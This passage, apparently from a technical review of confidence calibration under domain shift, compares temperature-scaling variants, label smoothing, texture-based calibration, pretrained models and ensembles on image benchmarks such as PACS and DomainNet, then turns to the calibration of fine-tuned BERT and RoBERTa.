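These results provide little evidence about consistency between whole domains. An image and its altered copy share both content and label, so identical predictions guarantee identical accuracy. Two pneumonia X-rays from different hospitals share only the label, and if one is sharp and the other blurred, the model should give them different confidence. Matching only the hospitals' average confidence allows for this, but domains with equal averages can still differ widely in accuracy.

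Altered copies of an image usually share its spurious cues. Rotating a red digit leaves it red, so a consistency penalty would be zero for a model that uses only colour, and that model would still fail once the colours reversed. The penalty might even favour colour, because the alterations disturb the digit's shape more. Comparing two domains might at least reveal that colour is more reliable in one than in the other.

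Training on altered copies can stop a model from relying on a cue if the alteration changes that cue. If each digit had a red copy and a green copy and the model had to treat them alike, it could use only shape and would stay calibrated when the colours reversed. But whoever chooses the alterations has to know that colour is the cue to remove. In another task, colour may help determine the label. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird that appears to become a different species when its colours change. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the alterations are unrelated to the difference between the domains.

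The most informative pairs would show the same content in two domains, such as one patient X-rayed at two hospitals. The lungs would be the same in both images but the metal token would differ, so penalizing differences between the model's two predictions would discourage it from relying on the token, even if nobody had identified the token as a problem. Ordinary collections of hospital images rarely contain such pairs.

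## Paintings, cartoons and sketches: fitting the temperature on several domains

Training on altered images or adding a penalty usually changes accuracy along with calibration. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, so any change in ECE must come from confidence. Three research groups have used labelled images from several domains to choose a temperature for a domain they had no data from. The expectation consistency loss, introduced earlier with the machine bearings, barely affects accuracy, so changes in ECE again come mostly from confidence.

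### Why the source temperature is usually too low

Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a margin of 4, which means 98.2% confidence. If it is right on 95% of held-out source images, the fitted temperature is 1.36, which lowers confidence to 95%. If it is right on only 80% of images in a new domain, the correct temperature there is 2.89. With the source temperature, its confidence there stays at 95%, which is 15 points too high. Networks usually make more mistakes in a new domain without becoming correspondingly less confident, so they usually need a higher temperature there.

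PACS, the set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from the previous section, has seven classes of object, and researchers usually train on three styles and test on the fourth. In *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, an 18-layer ResNet had an average ECE of 9.8% in the unseen style. A temperature fitted on held-out images from the three training styles reduced this to 9.1%, while one fitted with labels from the unseen style reduced it to 3.6%. The first temperature therefore achieved just over a tenth of the second's improvement.

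Photographs were the exception, with an ECE of only 1.3% before any scaling. The network had already been trained on photographs, since it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

### A temperature from similar images

In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained the classifier on some domains and fitted the temperature on others. The calibration images, like the target images, therefore come from domains the classifier did not see in training.

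They justify this with a bound that holds under covariate shift. Let $w(x)$ be how much more common an input is in the target domain than in the calibration data, and let $\ell$ be the loss on one example at temperature $t$. Then

$$\bigl|L_{\text{cal}}(t) - L_{\text{target}}(t)\bigr| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(w)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[\ell^2]}$$

In the earlier X-ray example, the weights were 0.2 for sharp images and 1.8 for blurred ones, giving a variance of 0.64. If images from other hospitals raised the blurred share of the calibration data from 50% to 80%, the weights would be 0.5 and 1.125, with a variance of 0.06. The bound would shrink to less than a third of its old value, provided the average squared loss stayed the same. More calibration domains make it more likely that some of the data resemble the target.

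The simplest version of the method fits one temperature to all the calibration images pooled together. Another sorts those images into eight or nine clusters by the network's internal features and fits a temperature to each cluster. Each test image then gets the temperature of the cluster with the nearest centre. A third version fits a linear regression that predicts a cluster's temperature from its average features, then applies the regression to each test image.

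Gong and colleagues tested these on Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 classes in four styles, and DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles. The figures are ECE in the unseen style, in percent, averaged over 12 ways of dividing up the domains for Office-Home and 60 for DomainNet.

| Temperature | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| Fitted on the training domains | 10.5 | 16.9 |
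| One for all calibration images | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| From the nearest cluster | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Predicted by regression | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Fitted with target labels | 3.9 | 2.0 |

On Office-Home, fitting the temperature on the training domain made calibration worse overall. The classifiers were presumably underconfident on held-out images from that domain, so the fitted temperature raised their confidence.

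Most of the improvement came from calibrating on new domains. On DomainNet, this cut the ECE by 9 points, and choosing the nearest cluster cut it by another 1.4. The nearest cluster gave a lower ECE than the pooled temperature in 38 of the 60 DomainNet splits but in only 4 of the 12 Office-Home splits.

Clustering helped most when the pooled temperature was far off. One classifier was trained on sketches and paintings, calibrated on quick drawings, infographics and clip art, and tested on photographs. Its ECE was 18.2% with the pooled temperature, 7.7% with the training temperature and 4.9% with the temperature of the nearest cluster. The pooled temperature probably did badly because a temperature suited to crude drawings is too high for photographs. In other splits the pooled temperature was nearly perfect, and clustering made calibration worse. For a classifier trained on infographics and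 paintings and tested on sketches, the ECE was 0.9% with the pooled temperature and 4.8% with clusters.

When a single temperature was fitted to several domains pooled together, calibration error was lowest for target styles of intermediate realism, which were art in Office-Home and sketches in DomainNet. Gong and colleagues expected this because such styles have both more and less realistic neighbours, while photographs and crude drawings have neighbours on only one side.

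However, reserving domains for calibration leaves fewer for training. When Gong and colleagues instead trained on three Office-Home domains and calibrated on held-out images from the same three, average accuracy in the unseen domain rose from 51.6% to 63.4%. The ECE was 7.0%, about the same as with separate calibration domains, so training on all three domains is the better choice on that dataset.

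### A temperature for each image

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, also predict temperatures from a network's internal features, but they start from the domains themselves instead of clusters. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature $\hat T_k$ on labelled images from each calibration domain $k$.
2. Label every image in that domain with $\hat T_k$, and fit a linear regression from the image's features to this number.
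3. For a new image, predict a temperature from its features and divide its logits by it.

The method requires domain labels for the calibration images but not for new images. Since each image gets its own temperature, the method can lower confidence more on a heavily blurred photograph than on a sharp one, which a single temperature fitted to both cannot do. The regression learns from thousands of images, whereas Gong and colleagues' regression learns from only eight or nine cluster averages, which may be why theirs was so erratic. On one DomainNet split, it had an ECE of 27.6%, compared with 4.0% for a single temperature.

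Yu and colleagues tested the method on corrupted ImageNet pictures, on landmark photographs with each user's collection as a domain, and on RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on domains not used for calibration. The last three columns give the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each domain, averaged over domains. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

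| Dataset | ECE, unscaled | ECE, one temperature | ECE, one per image | Gap, unscaled | Gap, one temperature | Gap, one per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| RxRx1 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 | 26.2 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| Landmarks | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The method improved calibration on RxRx1 by a large amount with only four calibration domains, but it hardly helped on landmarks. The ECE probably understates the improvement on ImageNet because Yu and colleagues used 100 bins. With about 10,000 images in each domain, chance can add up to 3 points to the ECE even when calibration is perfect. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy doesn't depend on bins, and it was less than half as large as with a single temperature.

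The ImageNet test was also fairly easy, because Yu and colleagues fitted the temperatures on clean images and on corruptions of the lowest and highest severity, then tested on the severities in between. In a harder test, they fitted on clean images and the first four severities and tested on the fifth. A single temperature then gave a higher ECE than no scaling for three of the four networks. On EfficientNet-B1, it raised the ECE from 6.4% to 10.5%. Using a separate temperature for each image also raised that network's ECE, to 8.3%, but gave the lowest ECE for the other three. EfficientNet-B1's training had included altered images, which Yu and colleagues suggest made it more robust to severe corruption than the others.

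Their theory supports this. They prove that a calibration method's error in a new domain is bounded by three main quantities: its error on the known domains, the distance from the new domain to the closest mixture of known ones, and the error that even the best single calibration function would have on both. A severity beyond the known range can be far from every such mixture.

### Swapping style and content

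*Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration* returns to a single temperature for all images. It creates altered versions of each image inside the network, then chooses the temperature by comparing the predictions for the original and the altered versions.

An early layer of an image network produces many channels, each a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each position. For each channel, the method calls the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions the style, and what remains the content:

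$$z = \sigma \cdot \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 at four positions in one image. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so its content is −1, −1, 1 and 1. Suppose the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in a second image. Giving the first image the second one's style produces 9, 9, 11 and 11. The values are still highest at the same positions, but their level and contrast have changed.

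For a pair of source images $i$ and $j$ of the same class, the method makes one version of $i$ with the style of $j$ and another with the content of $j$. It passes both through the rest of the network and adds two penalties to the usual negative log-likelihood:

$$L = L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda_1 D\bigl[p_i(T)\,\|\,p_{\text{style}}\bigr] + \lambda_2 D\bigl[p_i(T)\,\|\,p_{\text{content}}\bigr]$$

Here $p_i(T)$ is the prediction for the original image after temperature scaling, and the other two are the predictions for the altered versions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when the two predictions are identical. The network's weights stay fixed, so training adjusts only $T$.

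The published formula divides only the original image's logits by $T$, so the altered version's prediction serves as a fixed target for the original's. If the formula divided both sets of logits, a very high temperature would make any two predictions agree. In the two-class example with a margin of 4 and 95% accuracy on source images, ordinary fitting gives a temperature of 1.36. Suppose that in another style every margin drops to 1.5, or 82% confidence. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no content penalty, the best temperature rises to about 1.9, and confidence on the original images falls from 95% to 89%. If the model is equally confident in the new domain but only 80% accurate, its overconfidence there shrinks from 15 points to 9. The restyled images stand in for the new domain, but they aren't guaranteed to lower confidence by the right amount.

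### Results on PACS

The researchers compared their method with ordinary temperature scaling, the methods of Gong and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, and a method that fits the temperature to source images with added noise. All of them kept the same network, so accuracy was 78% throughout. The table gives the ECE, in percent, for each unseen style.

| Temperature | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
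|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 12.3 | 1.3 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Fitted on source images | 9.7 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 14.2 | 9.1 |
| Fitted on noisy source images | 8.2 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| From the nearest cluster (Gong) | 9.9 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| One per image (Yu) | 10.3 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| Consistency-guided | 3.2 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Fitted with target labels | 3.8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

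On art, cartoons and sketches, consistency-guided scaling did better than a temperature fitted with target labels. This is possible because the fitted temperature minimises the negative log-likelihood, and a different temperature can give the lowest ECE. On photographs, the method raised the ECE from 1.3% to 8.6%, presumably by making a well-calibrated network underconfident. An average over the four styles doesn't show this increase, and an engineer who doesn't know whether the next domain will be hard or easy can't tell whether the method will help.

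Results on three other datasets were mixed. On Office-Home the average ECE was 4.8%, compared with 9.8% for ordinary temperature scaling, and on four collections of digits it was 6.5%, compared with 11.1%. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, it was 12.9%, compared with 13.1% for Yu and colleagues' method, a difference well within the margin of error.

Ordinary and consistency-guided scaling each fit a single temperature, so they can differ only in how high it is. Any higher temperature would produce the pattern seen on PACS, with large gains on hard styles and a loss on the easy one. The paper's variations support this reading. A simpler penalty, which compares the predictions for two images of the same class without swapping style or content, reduced the average ECE to 6.3% on PACS and 5.3% on Office-Home. On Office-Home, that is about nine tenths of the full method's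 gain over ordinary scaling. A useful control would be to multiply the source temperature by a fixed factor, such as 1.5, on every dataset. If that did as well, the benefit would have little to do with style or content.

### Unstable predictions and overconfidence

The method grew out of an observation about individual images. For each PACS test image in the unseen style, the researchers made four predictions, one with the image's own style and one with a style drawn from each of the three source domains. They then measured how much the logits varied. In a separate test, they added random noise to the content at five levels, the lowest being zero. In both tests, images with more variable logits had a higher ECE. When they compared the 5% of images with the most variable logits to the 5% with the least variable, predictions for the most variable images tended to be overconfident.

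This comparison shows only a correlation, although the paper calls it a causality analysis. The researchers sorted images by an existing property rather than making predictions more stable and checking whether overconfidence fell. An unfamiliar or ambiguous drawing could cause both problems, since the network would be likely to misclassify it and to change its answer when the style changes.

The size of the logits is another possible common cause. If one image's logits are twice as large as another's in every style, their variance across styles is four times as large, and the network is also more confident about that image. Sorting by variance therefore partly sorts by confidence. To test causation, researchers could train two networks that have equal accuracy and logits of similar size but differ in stability, and compare their calibration.

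The correlation could be useful even if it isn't causal. For example, a hospital could send the scans with the most unstable predictions to a physician. But consistency-guided scaling doesn't use the correlation this way, because it applies the same temperature to stable and unstable images.

### Using unlabelled images from the target domain

The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues trains the whole network and assumes covariate shift. It also uses unlabelled target images, so unlike the other methods, it has information about how the network behaves in the new domain.

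Dong and colleagues report its results on PACS for a ResNet-50. PseudoCal, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled target images, blends them to create artificial data for calibration. The ECE figures are percentages, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Unseen style | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, source temperature | ECE, PseudoCal | ECE, expectation consistency | Change in accuracy |
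|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 22.3 | 20.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 | +0.7 |
| Art | 33.1 | 31.9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| Cartoon | 25.1 | 24.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | +0.6 |
| Sketch | 23.1 | 23.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | −1.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains are gains in calibration. The advantage over PseudoCal is about half a point on average, which is small next to the variation between training runs. Access to target images isn't enough by itself, though. The reweighting method of Wang and colleagues also uses them, and it left the ECE at 22% on photographs and 25% on cartoons. (These figures aren't comparable with the 4.3% for consistency-guided scaling, because the networks differ and this one started out far more overconfident.)

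The method also helped under a much larger shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, where a network trained on photographs must recognise sketches in 1,000 classes, the ECE of a large vision transformer fell from 55.8% to 12.9%, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

Training batches are small. With 100 images split into ten confidence groups, each group has about ten images, so the source and target averages differ by chance even when the true averages are equal. The penalty would then push the network to correct differences that don't exist. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running averages for each group across batches, which made training more stable in most of their tests.

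A more basic weakness is that the extra output layer, which estimates the chance that each image is classified correctly, learns only from source labels. Even if covariate shift holds exactly, the layer may overestimate this chance for sketches if it has never trained on one. The results suggest that its estimates were good enough on these datasets, but a user without target labels couldn't check.

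To support their claim that calibration is easier in the source domain, Dong and colleagues report that a network trained on scanned digits and house numbers has an ECE of 1.54% in its source domains and 16.2% on MNIST. The contrast is plausible, but their main results give the same 1.54%, with the same standard deviation, as the ECE on MNIST after calibration with target labels. The source figures for PACS and ImageNet-Sketch are repeated in the same way, so it is unclear what any of the source figures measure.

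### When similarity between domains helps

Only the methods of Gong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues use similarity to the new data. The nearest-cluster method measures it directly, as a distance between features. The regression of Yu and colleagues uses it indirectly, by giving images with similar features similar temperatures. They also tried taking the temperature from the most similar calibration images. For the ResNet-50 on RxRx1, this gave an ECE of 5.4% in unseen domains, compared with 5.3% for the linear regression, so explicitly searching for neighbours did not improve calibration.

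Both methods did well when the classifier had not trained on the calibration domains and those domains needed different temperatures. On PACS, neither did much better than a single source temperature. The calibration images all came from styles that the network had trained on and classified well, so even the temperature for the source image most similar to a sketch was too low. Consistency-guided scaling uses styles from all the source domains, whether or not they resemble the target, and had less than half the ECE. Choosing the most similar domain can therefore help only if at least one candidate is about as hard for the network as the new domain.

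Choosing a temperature by similarity also does not protect against a change in the relation between a cue and the label, as in the coloured digits. The training images most similar to a red digit are other red digits, and their temperature suits the old relation between red and the label.

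## Eight image tasks with real shifts: pretrained models and simple remedies

The per-image temperatures of Yu and colleagues require labelled images from several calibration domains, a requirement that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) consider highly impractical. Their paper, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compares remedies that need labels only from the source data. It tests these remedies on shifts that occur in practice, such as a new scanner or hospital, rather than on artificial blur and noise.

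### The tasks and the models

| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Photographs of living things | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Entity30 | 30 | Photographs of living things and objects | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | Tissue from three hospitals | Tissue from two other hospitals, with different staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | One large collection | Another collection, with other scanners and patients |
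| Retina | 5 | Eye photographs from the United States | Eye photographs from France and India |
| Mammography | 4 | One scanner | Five other scanners and another type of image |
| iWildCam | 182 | Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |

In the X-ray, retina, iWildCam and DomainNet tasks, the class frequencies change along with the images.

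For each task, the researchers trained six network architectures from random starting weights with five losses, for a total of 240 models. They produced the other 180 by fine-tuning pretrained networks, which means training them further on the task. The pretrained networks included CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

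### Lowering confidence during training

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label $y$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with a softer target:

$$\tilde y = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and Roschewitz and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05. With two classes, the target for the correct class is 97.5%. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, as the Waterbirds section explained. With the softer target, the loss is lowest at a margin of 3.7 and rises at larger margins, so training does not push the margin past that point.

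Entropy regularisation keeps the ordinary label and subtracts a reward for spreading probability over the classes:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes have equal probability. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the study's value, the entropy reward cancels about 18% of the push towards higher confidence at a margin of 2, half of it at 5 and all of it at 10. This limits confidence much less than label smoothing does. Adding the entropy reward to label smoothing lowers the confidence that minimizes the loss on a training example from 97.5% to about 96.4%.

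The study also tested focal loss, which gives less weight to examples whose correct class already has a high probability. Without any calibration after training, the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six, and neither penalty alone was as consistent. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination's ECE was half that of ordinary training. Accuracy was similar for all five losses, so the improvement came from changes in the models' confidence.

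Both penalties keep the same strength throughout training. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) objects that label smoothing uses the same constant whether or not annotators agree on an image. *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) adds that such uniform rules address only overconfidence, although the model may be underconfident on some training examples.

### Calibrating with pictures of textures

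An engineer can also lower confidence after training by adding unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for every task, including the medical ones. They labeled each texture with equal probability for every class, then fitted the temperature to the textures and the ordinary calibration images together. Confident predictions on the textures raise the loss, which pushes the temperature up.

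In the previous section's two-class example, every image had a margin of 4 and the network was right on 95% of source images, so the fitted temperature was 1.36. Suppose the engineer adds one texture for every ten source images, and the network gives the textures a margin of 4 too. The temperature rises to 1.74 and confidence falls from 95% to 91%. In a new domain with 80% accuracy, overconfidence falls from 15 points to 11, but the network becomes underconfident by 4 points on source images. Textures that already get 50% confidence would not affect the fitted temperature, because a 50% prediction stays at 50% at any temperature.

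On all eight tasks, the calibration methods that used textures gave the best calibration under shift, by both ECE and Brier score. But on Living17, Entity30, Camelyon17, chest X-rays and retina images, lower calibration error under shift tended to come with higher calibration error on source data, so an engineer who expects little shift may do better without the textures. Their benefit may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the ratio of one texture to ten source images after comparing results on shifted data, which an engineer wouldn't have. After calibration, no training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy.

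### Why methods designed for shift did no better

Energy-based calibration had the best published results on corrupted images when the study began. It sets a temperature for each image based on the image's energy, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. For the cat photograph in the first section, that sum was 23.8, so the energy is −3.2. The method learns which energies are typical of correct predictions and which are typical of mistakes and unrelated images, then lowers the temperature for the former and raises it for the latter.

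The method thus uses unrelated images, but earlier comparisons had not used those images with the other methods. When Roschewitz and colleagues did so, temperature scaling with textures was at least as good under shift, and a statistical test found no significant differences between the calibration methods that used textures. The advantage seems to have come from the extra images rather than the energy formula.

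Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature based on how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours among known images. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some calibration methods worse on Camelyon17, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. Such a method can work only if the images the network gets wrong also have unusual features.

### Pretraining and ensembles

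Fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, even ones with energy-based calibration. A vision transformer that started from DINOv2's weights was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so larger size was not the reason. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate, and the study did not compare models of equal accuracy, so some of their lower ECE must reflect fewer mistakes. Adding textures to the calibration set still improved the fine-tuned models' calibration.

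More pretraining data does not necessarily improve calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, but the ECE after temperature scaling barely changed, at 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. These figures are for unshifted images, so they don't contradict the benefit that Roschewitz and colleagues found under shift. They suggest that having some broad pretraining may matter more than the amount.

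Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random groups of three trained models. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned models had the best results in the study. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than fitting one temperature after averaging, although the second method gave lower ECE on the source data of five tasks.

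A likely reason is that averaging calibrated models tends to produce underconfidence, as noted with the 2019 benchmark. This is an error on source data, but in a new domain, where accuracy drops, the lower confidence can be closer to the actual accuracy. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes the underconfidence. The underconfidence would also explain why textures, which helped single models, often made ensembles worse, because textures lower confidence further.

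### Recent models that start out underconfident

Hekler and colleagues found that recent models are underconfident on ImageNet, which is another reason why a model might look well calibrated after a shift. They compared three recent models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin and a vision transformer). The older vision transformer's accuracy of 81.8% was lower than ConvNeXt's, but its ECE of 3.8% was less than half of ConvNeXt's. Temperature scaling reduced the older model's ECE only to 2.1%, slightly above ConvNeXt's ECE after scaling.

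Besides corrupted images, Hekler and colleagues used two sets of new photographs. ImageNet-V2 was collected by the same procedure as the original ImageNet, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. On ImageNet-A, calibration became much worse in the older models but stayed about the same in the recent ones, and ConvNeXt was still underconfident.

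Temperature scaling can reduce this advantage. For ConvNeXt, a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet pictures greatly reduced the ECE on ImageNet-V2 but raised it on ImageNet-A. For EVA, it raised the ECE on both. ResNet and the older transformer improved on both sets. Correcting underconfidence can worsen calibration under a shift, as it did for EVA on corrupted images. The older models' temperatures lower confidence, which also helps under the shift. The recent models still had lower ECE than the older ones after scaling.

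Pretraining alone can't explain the underconfidence, because the older transformer was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and is overconfident. Hekler and colleagues also list architecture, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes. Label smoothing, one kind of regularisation, would produce such underconfidence.

For models that match images with text, the starting confidence can depend on how the scores are scaled. Such a model scores a class by the similarity between the image and the class name. If the similarities are 0.30 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", the softmax gives "cat" a probability of only 52%. Multiplying both similarities by 50 first raises this to 99% without changing the features. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that the raw similarities of CLIP and SigLIP give nearly uniform probabilities, and corrects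 them with a temperature.

With a suitable scale, these models can be well calibrated on new data. In *M-PFT* (2026), which adjusts the text prompts of such models, the average ECE over four shifted versions of ImageNet was 3.9% without tuning, 3.0% with a baseline method and 2.0% with the paper's new method.

### A disagreement from satellite images

There seems to be no exact replication of either 2025 study, but *Beyond Accuracy* reports less favourable results for pretrained networks. Of its 16 networks, eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one uses random patterns instead of learned features. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. The table gives average ECE, in percent, on clean images and at the middle level of each corruption.

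| Pretraining | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, sensor noise | ECE, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 84.7 | 3.4 | 40 | 69 | 17 |
| Ordinary photographs | 83.9 | 3.8 | 24 | 43 | 7 |
| None | 73.9 | 3.9 | 65 | 92 | 17 |

Even the networks pretrained on ordinary photographs became badly overconfident. The ECE of one, a large ConvNeXt, rose from 5% on clean images to 26% at the middle level of cloud and 52% at the highest. It was pretrained differently from Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt, and its features stayed fixed, so the two results don't directly conflict. But they show that the good behaviour on ImageNet is not a general property of recent networks. Hekler and colleagues themselves found that it disappeared after fine-tuning on skin lesions.

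The two main groups had almost the same ECE on clean images and only slightly different accuracy under corruption, so neither seems to explain the large difference between them. *Beyond Accuracy* links the difference to how the features respond to corruption. On a scale where 1 means that corruption leaves the arrangement of images in feature space unchanged, the satellite networks scored 0.82 and the photograph networks 0.61. The satellite networks' features lost just as much information about the class, but the classifier's confidence changed less.

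On average, 14% of the satellite networks' predictions were wrong, had more than 90% confidence and belonged to images whose features had moved more than the median amount. The photograph networks averaged 6%. One satellite network, Panopticon, had rigid features, but only 3% of its predictions were errors of this kind, so rigidity isn't enough to cause them. The satellite and photograph networks also differ in architecture and in the alterations used during pretraining.

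Ensembles helped less here than in the study of eight tasks. Under the heaviest cloud, an ensemble reduced the ECE of the Clay network by 15 points from 73%, but raised that of the Prithvi network by 3 points. Each ensemble combined five linear classifiers trained on the same fixed features, so its members probably made many of the same mistakes. Roschewitz and colleagues instead combined separately trained networks, often with different architectures.

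### Lower confidence with the same cue

Training or calibration that lowers every confidence can improve ECE under shift while the model relies on a spurious cue as much as before. On the coloured digits, label smoothing moves each of the best pooled predictor's probabilities slightly towards 50%. The predictor still follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so none of its answers change. The table gives its ECE in points, to show how much of the error such a remedy can remove.

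| Smoothing | Training pool | Colour useless | Colour reversed | Accuracy, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.9 | 64.1 | 10% |
| λ = 0.05 | 1.8 | 28.4 | 62.9 | 10% |
| λ = 0.3 | 10.5 | 20.9 | 56.9 | 10% |

Smoothing at the strength Roschewitz and colleagues used removes barely a point of the error after the colours reverse. The much larger gains on Living17 and Entity30 suggest that a good part of the overconfidence there came from logits that grew too large on memorised training images. Smoothing stops that growth, but it has little effect on overconfidence that comes from a change in what a cue means.

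### Has pretraining weakened the cues?

Broad pretraining might give a network better features for the object itself, so that fine-tuning relies less on cues specific to the training domain. It might instead leave that reliance unchanged and only change the network's initial level of confidence. The invented models below show why ECE alone can't distinguish these two effects. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

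| | Source accuracy | Source confidence | Target accuracy | Target confidence | Gap, source | Gap, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 85% | 60% | 80% | +5 | +20 |
| Same cues, lower confidence | 80% | 70% | 60% | 65% | −10 | +5 |
| Weaker cues | 80% | 85% | 75% | 83% | +5 | +8 |

Only the third model is more robust than the older one. The second has the lowest calibration error in the target domain, and its error falls after the shift, but it loses 20 points of accuracy and only 5 points of confidence, just as the older model does.

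Minderer and colleagues compared models after temperature scaling on clean data, which largely removes differences in starting calibration. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, calibration still worsened more slowly in the vision transformers than in most other families. Together with Hekler and colleagues' results after scaling, this is evidence that starting calibration doesn't fully explain the difference. It doesn't show that the newer models use fewer spurious cues, because they are also more accurate on altered pictures, and blur doesn't change what a background indicates about an object.

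Another measure is how often a wrong answer gets lower confidence than a right one. With two classes, a single temperature can't change how predictions rank by confidence, so an improvement would mean the model's confidence had become more informative. In *Beyond Accuracy*, withholding the least confident tenth of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell to about zero as corruption increased.

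The most direct test would change the cue and keep the object the same. In the earlier Waterbirds example, the bird contributed a margin of 3 towards the correct answer and the forest contributed 8 against it, so the network was wrong with 99.3% confidence. If pretraining only halved the logits, the contributions would be 1.5 and 4, and the network would still be wrong, with 92% confidence. If pretraining reduced the forest's contribution to 2 and left the bird's at 3, the network would be right with 73% confidence. Researchers could measure both contributions by testing the same birds on grey and forest backgrounds. To attribute a difference to pretraining, they would need to compare networks that had the same architecture and fine-tuning data and differed only in their pretraining.

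## Language models: fine-tuned on one task, tested on another

Like the pretrained image models in the previous section, language models learn from broad data before engineers train them further on one task. Several studies have trained a model on one set of questions and measured its calibration on another.

### BERT and RoBERTa in 2020

An early test of this kind came from Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 110 million parameters each, on three tasks. For each task they had a second dataset that the models had not trained on:

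- Inference: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? The models trained on SNLI and faced new kinds of writing in MNLI.
- Paraphrase: do two texts mean the same? The training pairs were questions from the website Quora (QQP), and the new pairs were tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- Continuation: which of four endings is the most plausible? The models trained on SWAG. The new set, HellaSWAG, exploits statistical biases of pretrained models.

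These models end in a softmax over the possible answers, so confidence means the same thing as it does for image classifiers. The table compares RoBERTa with ESIM, an older network without large-scale pretraining. All figures are percentages.

| Training set and new set | Model | Accuracy, training task | Accuracy, new set | ECE, training task | ECE, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
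| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| QQP, TwitterPPDB | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are generally better calibrated on new data, although the tweets are an exception. The HellaSWAG result is better than it looks, because RoBERTa's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Accuracy fell by 41 points, and mean confidence fell by at least 27, from at least 80.7% on SWAG to at most 53.6% (accuracy plus ECE) on HellaSWAG. Confidence fell far less in most of the image tests.

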